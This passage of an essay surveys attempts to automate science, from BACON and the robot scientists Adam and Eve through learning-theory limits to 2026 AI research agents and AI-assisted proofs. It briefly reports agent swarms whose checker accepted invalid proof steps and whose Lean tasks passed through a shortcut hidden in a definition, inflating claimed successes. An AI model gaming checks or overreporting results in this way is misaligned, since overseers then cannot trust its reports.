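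People had also decided that distance and period were the quantities to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Donald Gillies's objection that a program like BACON cannot determine which data are relevant or what form of law to look for. Simon knew this, and in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987) he compares the need for suitable data to the first step in a recipe for rabbit stew, which is to catch the rabbit. He also reported that four of fourteen college students found Kepler's law when given the numbers unlabeled, and he took this as evidence that great discoveries use ordinary thinking. But if students can fit the formula, that was probably not the hard part of Kepler's achievement.

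A related program, STAHL, worked out what substances are made of from lists of chemical reactions, and its answers depended on how people described those reactions. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. When the researchers described the reactions in those terms, STAHL concluded that charcoal contains phlogiston. When they described them in terms of oxygen, it gave the modern answers. Alai concludes that STAHL discovered neither theory and only applied the one it was given.

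Gillies also complains that BACON found no law that scientists did not already know. Simon and colleagues admitted this, and accepted that until such a program made a substantial new discovery, critics could say that its programmers had implicitly given it the answers. They had looked for such hidden answers in their own rules and thought the rules were reasonably free of them.

Simon and colleagues also discuss AM, a mathematics program by Douglas Lenat that had no set problem to solve. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and hundreds of rules for building new ones and scoring how interesting they were, and it worked on whatever scored highest. In about an hour it arrived at the whole numbers, multiplication and the primes, and it conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way. It then turned to numbers with unusually many factors, which the Indian mathematician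 Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied, though the work at first seemed new. AM shows that a program can choose its own questions, although Lenat wrote the rules for what counted as interesting and AM could not prove its conjectures.

The programs also worked alone, and Downes objects that real discoveries come from people working together. Simon's group wrote a program that retraced how the biochemist Hans Krebs discovered the way the body makes urea. It modelled a single mind, but for much of the time Krebs's assistant did all the experiments. Downes accepts that a program could in principle model both men, so his objection applies to Simon's programs and not to machines in general.

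### DENDRAL

Some early programs did produce new results, because their makers wanted answers to open problems. DENDRAL, begun in 1965, interpreted measurements from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments and weighs them. The chemist must then work out how the atoms were arranged, and a fairly small molecule may have thousands of possible arrangements. DENDRAL used chemists' knowledge to discard most of them and compared the rest with the measurements. King says it reached expert level in its specialised domain. A later program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned rules for interpreting the measurements from examples. According to the OECD, it was part of the planning for the Viking probes to Mars, which were too far away for scientists to direct closely.

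Gillies credits a successor, GOLEM, with finding "new laws of nature" in 1991. Its rules used the sequence of a protein's building blocks to predict how stretches of the protein would fold. Alai replies that these rules were very narrow and failed about a fifth of the time, so they may be only correlations. He thinks such programs found new regularities but no new theories.

### Adam

DENDRAL and BACON relied on measurements that people had made. The Robot Scientist project connected a reasoning program to a laboratory so that the program could choose and make its own measurements. The project published its first results in 2004. Many later accounts call the machine that produced them Adam, although Sparkes and colleagues say Adam was commissioned at the end of 2005.

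The 2004 system had a model of how yeast makes one group of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The model consisted of statements in logic about which gene makes which enzyme, which reaction the enzyme speeds up, and what the reaction uses and produces. The program could deduce from these statements and a list of nutrients whether a strain of yeast could make everything it needed to grow.

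Suppose yeast turns substance A into B, B into C, and C into an amino acid it needs to grow. A gene makes the enzyme for either the first step or the second, and researchers have a strain that lacks this gene. If they add B to the strain's food, it will grow if the gene is for the first step but not if it is for the second. Adding C wouldn't show which step the gene is for, because the yeast would grow either way.

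C might be the cheaper chemical, however, so the program had to weigh the price of an experiment against what it would reveal. For each possible experiment it estimated the total cost of reaching the answer:

price of this experiment + (average price of a later experiment × expected number still needed).

Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and later experiments cost £10 each on average. One experiment costs £12 and splits the hypotheses two against two, which leaves one more experiment to do, so the expected total is £22. Another costs only £10 but splits them one against three. A quarter of the time, it identifies the correct hypothesis. Otherwise three hypotheses remain, and separating them takes 1⅔ more experiments on average, so the expected total is £10 + ¾ × 1⅔ × £10, or £22.50. The program would therefore choose the £12 experiment.

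*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that this strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and that it was competitive with human performance. But the project's page, *Proof of Principle Experiments*, describes the task as rediscovering facts that biologists already knew, with at most five rounds of experiments over about ten days. So the 2004 work showed that a machine could choose experiments well, but it was open to the same complaint as BACON, that it had found nothing new.

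Adam was built to answer that complaint. Its model covered much more of yeast metabolism, and it looked for genes missing from the model. Its hardware included a freezer, three incubators and three robotic arms. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could run about 1,000 new experiments and make more than 200,000 observations a day. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) report that it tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. The experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence.

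One of the enzymes helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Biochemists had known since the 1960s that yeast has at least two versions of it. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, Adam's database contained only one gene for this enzyme, which came from a rat. Adam found three similar genes in yeast, and its growth experiments supported all three hypotheses. When several genes make the same enzyme, removing one may hardly affect growth, because the others still work. That helps to explain why people had overlooked these genes, and why a machine that could repeat small measurements many times was useful.

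The researchers checked these conclusions by hand, testing directly for the enzyme's activity instead of inferring it from growth, and the results matched Adam's. They also found strong evidence already in the literature for six of the 20 hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open because its database was incomplete. Even in the lysine case, other scientists had already shown that one of the three genes makes a protein with the right activity. Adam's conclusion about the gene YIL033C, which overlooked the kinase explanation, was probably wrong. Adam still produced a modest set of new facts about yeast, while BACON never produced any new facts.

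Adam also left an unusually complete record, which links 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth to the hypotheses they were meant to test, in a tree of more than 10,000 units of research. Anyone who doubts a conclusion can trace it back to the measurements, which is seldom possible with a human scientist's notebook.

### Eve

The same project's second robot, Eve, searched for drugs, especially for tropical diseases that attract little commercial research. The usual method is to test every compound in a large library against a biological target, then retest the promising ones. Eve instead tested some of the compounds, learned which features of their chemical structure were associated with activity, and used this to choose what to test next. It had to balance testing compounds similar to its best ones against exploring unfamiliar parts of the library, which might contain better ones.

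In their 2018 essay, King and colleagues say that Eve was more economical than standard screening, according to a cost model. They also describe one confirmed result from the original system, published in 2015. Eve found that TNP-470, a compound developed against cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme of *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. The finding was useful, but it is an early step in finding a drug, and most compounds that get this far never become medicines.

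### From narrow cases to all of science

Adam made several new discoveries, which refutes the claim that no machine can make one. These discoveries do not show that machines could do all of science, because people had chosen Adam's question and the terms in which it could answer. Eve had even less freedom, since people supplied both the target and the library.

The OECD essay tries to generalize from these cases to all of science by comparing it with chess. Chess programs played badly at first and improved until they beat the world champion, and the essay suggests that robot scientists could progress in the same way from simple research to the level of Newton and Einstein. But beginners and champions play chess by the same rules, so a chess program can improve just by searching better, whereas Einstein changed what physicists meant by time. With more robot arms and a faster search, Adam would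 have found more genes but still missed the kinase.

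## What mathematics proves about the limits of learning machines

In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that nobody can build a learner that would eventually pick up any pattern in its data. Such a learner would have been an obvious remedy for gaps like the one in Adam's model of yeast. Several other mathematical arguments also seem to limit what machines can learn, and therefore how much of science they could do.

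### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to define a "degree of confirmation", a number for how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. If Carnap succeeded, a machine programmed with the definition would always make the best prediction the evidence allowed, which Putnam found hard to believe. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) quotes him on what would follow: "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

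Later writers use a simplified version of Putnam's argument, in which a learning machine must meet two conditions. It must be computable, meaning that a program can work out each of its predictions in a finite time. It must also learn every computable pattern. If some program could generate the data, the machine must, from some point onwards, always give the correct next item a probability above ½. Putnam proved that no machine meets both conditions.

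For every computable rule that predicts the next bit in an endless string of 0s and 1s, there is a computable string that the rule never learns. The rule gives the probability that the next bit is 1, based on the bits so far. To build the string, we compute this probability at each step, starting before there are any bits, and make the next bit 0 if the probability is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. The rule therefore never gives the correct next bit a probability above ½. The string is computable because a program can run the rule and choose each bit in this way.

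For example, a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace sets the probability that the next bit is a 1 at (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2).

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit written |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 3/6 | 0 |

The sequence keeps alternating, a pattern a child would soon notice. Laplace's rule can't detect it, because its predictions depend on how many ones have appeared and not on their order. They stay close to ½, as they would for tosses of a fair coin.

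Suppose we repair the rule so that it assigns a 90% probability to the alternation continuing if the bits so far have alternated without a break. Otherwise it uses Laplace's formula. The same construction now produces 0, 1, 1, 0, followed by 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. A child would notice this pattern too, and a third version of the rule could predict it, but that version would fail on some other sequence.

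The theorem rules out a single machine that learns every computable pattern. For each pattern there is still a machine that learns it, though it may be one built to expect that pattern. The theorem also covers only the worst case, a sequence designed to defeat one particular learner, and gives no reason to think that nature produces such sequences.

A less demanding definition of learning gives a more encouraging result. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* describes a learner that the Latvian computer scientist Karlis Podnieks devised in 1975. After seeing *n* bits, it runs the first log₂ *n* programs from a list of all possible programs. If one reproduces all *n* bits and then prints another, the learner predicts that extra bit. It never reuses a program that has predicted wrongly, so it makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million bits. Its error rate falls towards zero on every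 computable sequence.

But this learner sometimes gives no answer. If the right program is twentieth on the list, the learner may sometimes fail to answer during roughly the first million bits. A learner that must always answer can't match its performance, because every such learner gets all its predictions wrong on some computable sequence. Putnam's result still holds, because even a learner that is allowed not to answer never stops making mistakes on some computable sequence.

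### Solomonoff's universal predictor

A year after Putnam's paper, Ray Solomonoff published a method that does learn every computable pattern. It looks like a reply to Putnam, but Solomonoff worked independently of him. Solomonoff had studied physics at the University of Chicago, where, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he exchanged views with Carnap.

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, bases predictions on the lengths of the programs that could have produced the data. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. A program *n* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin *n* times. The method keeps every program whose output matches the data so far, then compares the total weight of those that print 1 next with the total weight of those that print 0.

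Suppose only two programs fit the data 0, 1, 0, 1. A 10-bit program prints 0 next, and a 13-bit program prints 1. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9. The full method weighs infinitely many programs in this way.

The method learns quickly, at least as measured by the number of mistakes. If a 100-bit program generates the data, that program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and keeps it, because it always fits the data. The product of the probabilities that the method gave to the bits that actually occurred therefore never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each time the method gives the correct bit a probability of ½ or less, this product at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves a more general version of this bound.

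Solomonoff's method doesn't contradict Putnam's theorem, because no program can carry it out. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence that the method failed to learn. The practical obstacle is that some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another, and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. Someone running the programs to add up their weights could never be sure whether a program that had stopped printing would next print a 1, a 0 or nothing more.

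A defender of the method might say that it is nearly computable. A computer can approximate the total weight of the programs that fit a given sequence by running more of them for longer, and its estimate can only rise towards the true value. If a learning machine only needed weights that a computer can approximate from below in this way, Solomonoff's method would qualify. On any sequence, its total loss, a standard measure of prediction error, would exceed that of any other qualifying machine by at most a fixed amount. It would seem to be the universal learner that Putnam had ruled out.

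Sterkenburg argues that this escape fails because a prediction is a ratio of two such totals. The probability of a 1 is the weight of the programs that fit the data with a 1 added, divided by the weight of those that fit the data so far. Both totals rise as the computation continues, so the ratio can move up or down, and nobody can tell whether the latest estimate is better than the one before. The predictions therefore fail the relaxed standard even though the weights meet it. If the standard is relaxed further to accept any prediction whose estimates eventually settle on a value, Putnam's construction works against that larger class of machines too. Sterkenburg shows that relaxing the standard again never helps.

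Anyone who tries to use the method faces the same problem, because at some point they have to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's construction gives a sequence it cannot learn. If no program could make that decision, nobody has a procedure to follow.

Some researchers still treat Solomonoff's method as an ideal that practical learning systems should approximate. Sterkenburg thinks this gives them little guidance, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation of it for some choice of universal machine. Every learner that anyone can build has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that help it learn some patterns and prevent it from learning others. He thinks researchers would do better to ask which assumptions suit their data.

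### Whether people can do better

Putnam thought his theorem did not apply to scientists. He described a method in which people propose hypotheses over time, and at each stage scientists use the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, scientists following this method will eventually adopt it and never drop it.

This method relies on people to supply the hypotheses. Any program that lists every computable hypothesis also lists some programs that stop producing predictions, so no program could supply all the computable hypotheses and nothing else. Putnam gave no evidence that human invention provides such a supply. Sterkenburg also repeats a question from the philosopher Kevin Kelly and colleagues about why Carnap's methods shouldn't have the same supply. A machine with that supply would do as well as Putnam's scientists.

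The theorem therefore applies to people as well as machines if people's predictions are computable, as they would be if a computer could simulate a brain. Belot presumes that they are. In that case, for any scientist there is a computable sequence that she would never learn, even if she lived for ever. Full automation doesn't require a universal learner anyway, since human scientists have done science without being universal learners. Putnam's theorem would count against machine scientists in particular only if people could do something that no computer can.

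### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do something no machine can, and Roger Penrose has defended a similar argument since 1989. Both rely on Kurt Gödel's work on formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could apply. Sterpetti, in *Mathematical Proofs and Scientific Discovery*, gives the two main results. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and it cannot prove its own consistency.

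Lucas argued that no machine can match a human mathematician. Suppose a machine could prove exactly the same statements of arithmetic as the mathematician. Its theorems would make up a formal system, *F*. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, *G*, that is true exactly when *F* does not prove it. If *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*, so *G* is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true, but the machine cannot prove it.

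The standard reply is that the reasoning shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician also has to know that *F* is consistent. But *F* would have to cover everything she could ever prove, and might be as complicated as her brain, so it is hard to see how she could know that it is consistent. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. In 1960, Putnam himself had made this reply to an earlier form of the argument.

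Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems than Lucas did. He held that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but did not claim to have proved it.

Even if Lucas were right, the consequences for mathematical research might be small. Sterpetti quotes Cristian Calude and Declan Thompson as saying that one standard system of axioms is enough for essentially all current mathematics. A machine limited to that system could in principle prove nearly everything that mathematicians have proved. AI has already solved open problems using ordinary proofs.

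Sterpetti makes a different argument against automating science. He holds that mathematicians advance mainly by finding plausible hypotheses that would solve a problem, and that deducing consequences from axioms is only part of the work. Finding hypotheses takes non-deductive reasoning, which may go wrong. Sterpetti accepts that people can write down rules for such reasoning, but says that no algorithmic method can choose which rule to apply in a given case. However, he counts a method as algorithmic only if it always gives a correct solution. Scientists have no guaranteed way of choosing rules either, and computers often run methods without that guarantee. Simon's program BACON used such a method to choose among its rules.

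### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram says in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that AI could not answer every scientific question, because of what he calls computational irreducibility. Even when scientists know the exact rules a system follows, there may be no faster way to find out what it will do than to work through every step.

Wolfram studies the limits of prediction with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. In rule 30, a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from a single black cell, this simple rule produces a pattern that looks largely random. A planet's orbit is much easier to predict, because Kepler's third law gives the length of its year without anyone having to track it through a full orbit. Wolfram calls such cases pockets of reducibility. He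 thinks there are always more to find and that science works by finding them.

Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton and tested whether it could predict how new patterns would continue. Its predictions were good when the behaviour was simple but only vaguely right when it was complicated. The network had about 800,000 adjustable values, which is tiny by current standards, and Wolfram acknowledges that better engineering might change such results. An AI system could also just run the automaton's rule, as a person would.

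Wolfram's general claim rests on his unproven conjecture that scientists and AI systems perform computations at most as sophisticated as those in the systems they study. If it is true, it limits human scientists as much as machines, as Wolfram says. Science would never be finished, but people could still automate it. The conjecture also suggests that even a very capable machine scientist would sometimes have to run a slow experiment or simulation because there is no quicker way to get the answer.

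### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Putnam and Gödel showed that some things are impossible even with unlimited time. More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), claim to prove that creating human-like intelligence is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could handle large cases. They conclude that any AI systems people build in the near future are "at best decoys".

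They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She wants a learning method that will find a program, within a set length limit, that behaves as a person might. The program only has to beat random guessing by a small margin. If two of the ten possible actions in each situation were human-like, guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the program would have to succeed slightly more often.

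The proof shows that such a method would also solve a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. The problem involves a source of examples, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program can label them all correctly, or no program that short can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to work out which is true. If Dr Ingenia's method worked on any examples, one could run it on these and test the program it found. The labels would follow a short rule if that program clearly beat a coin toss, and would not if it didn't. So if the problem is intractable, as computer scientists believe, Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

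Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof requires a method that works on almost any source of examples, whereas Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, make only moves that the rules allow. The proof shows that some sources are too hard to learn from, but not that human behaviour is one of them.

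Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the task of recognising the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that this task is intractable too, but neural networks learned to do it years ago. The same argument would make even the trivial task of telling bright images from dark ones intractable. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had an inductive bias that suited photographs, and Guerzhoy points out that some other bias might suit human behaviour.

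One could repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that we would learn nothing interesting about intelligence from such a failure, and that a repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part matters. He claims to show only that this proof fails to rule out human-like AI, not that such AI is feasible. His objection seems right, because a result about learning from arbitrary data cannot establish what a machine could learn from people.

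Even a sound proof would apply only to machines that learn to behave like people from examples of human behaviour, and a machine scientist doesn't have to work that way. Adam found genes in yeast without learning from any record of how biologists behave.

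## The view that current AI will take over research on computers within years

Nothing in mathematics rules out a machine scientist, and some people who build AI expect one in their own field within a few years. In May 2026 Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028, with no human involved, at more than 60%. Clark co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so he knows the work well and has a stake in it. His argument concerns AI research, but parts of it should apply to other work that needs only a computer, such as mathematics and data analysis.

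### Clark's argument

Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, give it more data or computing power, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. They also run many variations on existing experiments. Most progress comes from this engineering, though occasionally somebody has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

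AI has become very good at this engineering. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. But Clark also reports that AI agents did worse than AI companies' own researchers at improving small language models through further training. The best agents' versions scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the researchers' versions.

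Clark does not think AI can invent radical new ideas yet. He thinks it may not need to, because a system that did only the engineering could still produce a better successor, though more slowly than one that also had insights.

This leaves out the many ordinary judgements that fall between engineering and rare insight, such as which of several faults to fix first, whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and when to give up on an approach. A laboratory has to decide what to run next every week, even in years when it invents nothing like the transformer. Clark points out that software can choose which settings of an experiment to vary, which covers the simplest of these decisions. For the rest, his argument depends on AI having the judgement of a competent researcher, though not genius.

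### Systems that write papers

The AI Scientist, a 2024 program that turns ideas in machine learning into finished papers, was an early attempt to join all the steps of research. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes how it works. Given a subfield, a language model builds up a list of ideas, each with a rationale and a plan for testing it. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas too close to existing work. Then it writes and runs the code. The later version of the program tries many variants of an experiment, keeps the best and develops further variants from those. It takes notes after each run, writes the paper from its notes and plots, and sends the result to an automated reviewer.

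In 2025 the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the referees knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which were high enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned to do with any AI paper that passed.

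The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical submissions would have got in. The main conference accepted 32%, and the team's own researchers judged that none of its three papers was good enough for it. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues say this only saved money, since the system would have produced the same papers anyway, along with others. But someone would then have had to find the good papers among a larger number, which is also part of research. Other AI-written papers have also passed peer review, with varying levels of human involvement according to *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025).

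The automated reviewer also matters because many later systems rely on something similar. On papers from 2025, it was about as accurate as human reviewers, at 66% when its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected papers is averaged. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. This leniency makes it a poor filter for a program that can write as many papers as its funding allows.

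*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger system, built at Google. It starts with a research problem from a published paper, along with the paper's code and data. It lists the weaknesses of the existing method, proposes ways to fix them, and tries the most novel proposals on a small part of the data before running the promising ones in full. Once it has a method that beats the original, it removes the method's parts one at a time to see which matter. It then writes a paper, has a reviewing program criticise it, and runs further experiments to answer the criticisms. This takes two to three days and costs about $3,800 per problem.

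ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems from leading conferences. The average improvement was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. The system can also build on its own work, which is the kind of step-by-step progress Clark has in mind. Starting from a human method for splitting text into the units that language models read, it found successive improvements of 10.9%, 9.6% and 8.2%.

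Most of the evidence that ScientistTwo's papers are good comes from AI reviewers. The system uses one of them, ScholarPeer, to revise its drafts, so Nam and colleagues also used a second reviewer that played no part in the writing. This independent reviewer gave the papers an average of 5.7 out of 10, compared with 5.5 for a set of accepted human papers from one 2025 conference and 6.1 for papers that another conference had singled out as especially good. On 49 of the problems, a second round of revision improved the papers only by ScholarPeer's standard. ScholarPeer's average score rose from 6.9 to 7.6, while the independent reviewer's fell from 5.8 to 5.7.

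Nine human reviewers also compared 33 of the AI papers with accepted human papers and rated the two groups equal overall. They slightly preferred the human papers for their methods and the AI papers for their experiments. Because these reviewers were human, the result is hard to explain as an artefact of AI reviewing AI.

A human supplies the problem, though, and in these tests people had made many of the judgements before ScientistTwo started. All 107 problems came from papers that a leading conference had accepted. Researchers had already found a question worth asking, collected data and decided how to score an answer, and referees had agreed that the work was worthwhile.

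Similar systems do research on computers in fields outside AI. *Kosmos* (2025) describes one that takes a dataset and a broad objective, then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, forming hypotheses and reading about 1,500 papers per run. Scientists who worked with it said a single run did what would have taken them six months on average. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports to be accurate. At that rate, a report with fifty statements would contain about ten wrong ones. The reader would have to find them, though each statement links to the code or paper behind it.

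### Agents that choose their own problems

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University let the agents choose the problem as well. They had spent months building tools that kept a person closely involved, and had got little out of them. They then gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, a collection of papers and some software, and told them to make correct and useful progress and not to stop. An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. The two researchers supplied no scientific ideas, but they decided when to ask for papers and which of the agents' suggested topics to write up.

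Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. The agents also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments on catalysts, which nobody has carried out. Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked part of the output and found no major scientific error. They think most of it is solid research of ordinary importance. They estimate that checking everything would take one person more than seven months, allowing three working days for each paper or proposal.

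One of the drafts shows some of what the checking involves. Agents tried to prove, for each of 289 optimisation problems in a standard collection, that no solution could do better than a certain value. They first reported 269 successes. A later audit, also by agents, found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps. After repairs, 188 of the old proofs passed, and a new attempt brought the total to 203. Agents caught the mistake without human help, which is encouraging, but the work had looked finished until then.

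Unlike Adam and ScientistTwo, these agents chose their own problems, but they often chose ones that people had left open. Several of the more ambitious drafts claim to settle conjectures that other researchers had published. Many human researchers also choose problems this way, but it is easier than thinking of a question that nobody has asked. Whether the agents chose well will depend partly on whether anyone uses the results.

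### The proofs of 2026

AI has gone furthest beyond routine work in mathematics. A program such as Lean can check a proof step by step, an advantage that most fields lack.

In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that certain points at which a particular function equals zero all lie on one line. The model proved that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up from a previous best of about 42%, but it did not prove the full hypothesis. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model generated more than 600 ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. Mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, and the proof checker Lean verified the final version. A Lean proof of the whole hypothesis, also obtained with Claude, appeared in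 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted its appearance on 21 November and put off discussing it for a week.

OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, chose to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September about ten thousand of its agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working towards the same result for about a year with the help of AI, and posted proofs for related equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says his prompts to its software did not influence its work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied both the problem and the knowledge that it was ready to be solved, and that knowledge is a large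 part of choosing a problem well.

Later that month OpenAI said that the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems across most areas of mathematics. Nobody could referee work at that rate by hand, which makes programs like Lean more important. Lean confirms that a proof follows from its definitions and assumptions, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement is the claim people cared about. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a research swarm in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut hidden in a definition. Reading the statement is usually far less work for a referee than checking the whole proof.

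People had posed the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem long before AI worked on them, and mathematicians condensed the August proof afterwards. But AI took over finding the proof, the step that used to make mathematicians famous. When Clark wrote in May, one of his main mathematical examples was an attempt at about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which yielded 13 solutions, only one of them interesting. His remark that AI could not yet have radical ideas already looks too cautious, at least for precisely stated problems. The proofs give much less evidence about whether AI can find the problems.

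### What the companies measure

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

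By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure counts all the time agents spent running, whether or not they produced anything useful. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that the agents produced. This alone would prove little about who does the planning, because a plan may fill a page while the code to carry it out runs to thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says directly that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

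Anthropic has published similar figures. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Claude's success rate is more informative. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, it reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and counted one as a success only if nobody had to correct Claude. The rate covers only tasks that engineers had chosen to give Claude.

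Anthropic also describes one project that Claude agents ran almost from start to finish. The problem was how a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

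METR, which evaluates models from several companies, is best known for measuring their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to Clark, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for a 2022 model to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR estimated that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the most its tasks could measure at the time. Anthropic says the horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

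A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, so nobody can leave it alone for 16 hours of work and rely on the result. METR also has to be able to score each attempt, so someone has already decided what counts as success.

Unfavourable results need the same care. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure is evidence only about the model that failed, on the date it was tested. In one study they describe, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on the same open problems as two human teams, and experts rejected both of its papers. ScientistTwo uses the same model for its coding and experiments, and its papers did as well as human ones. The problems were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Newer models also do better on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks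 from real research, where Opus 4.8 scores 10%, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 53% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%.

### Testing judgement

Anthropic accepts that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Some critics think this judgement is the part that counts. Anthropic replies that even if Claude never acquires good judgement, people who spend their time setting directions while Claude does the rest will get far more done. That may well be true, but it is an argument for faster research that still involves people, not for full automation. Anthropic also suggests that judgement may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes, and this suggestion can be tested.

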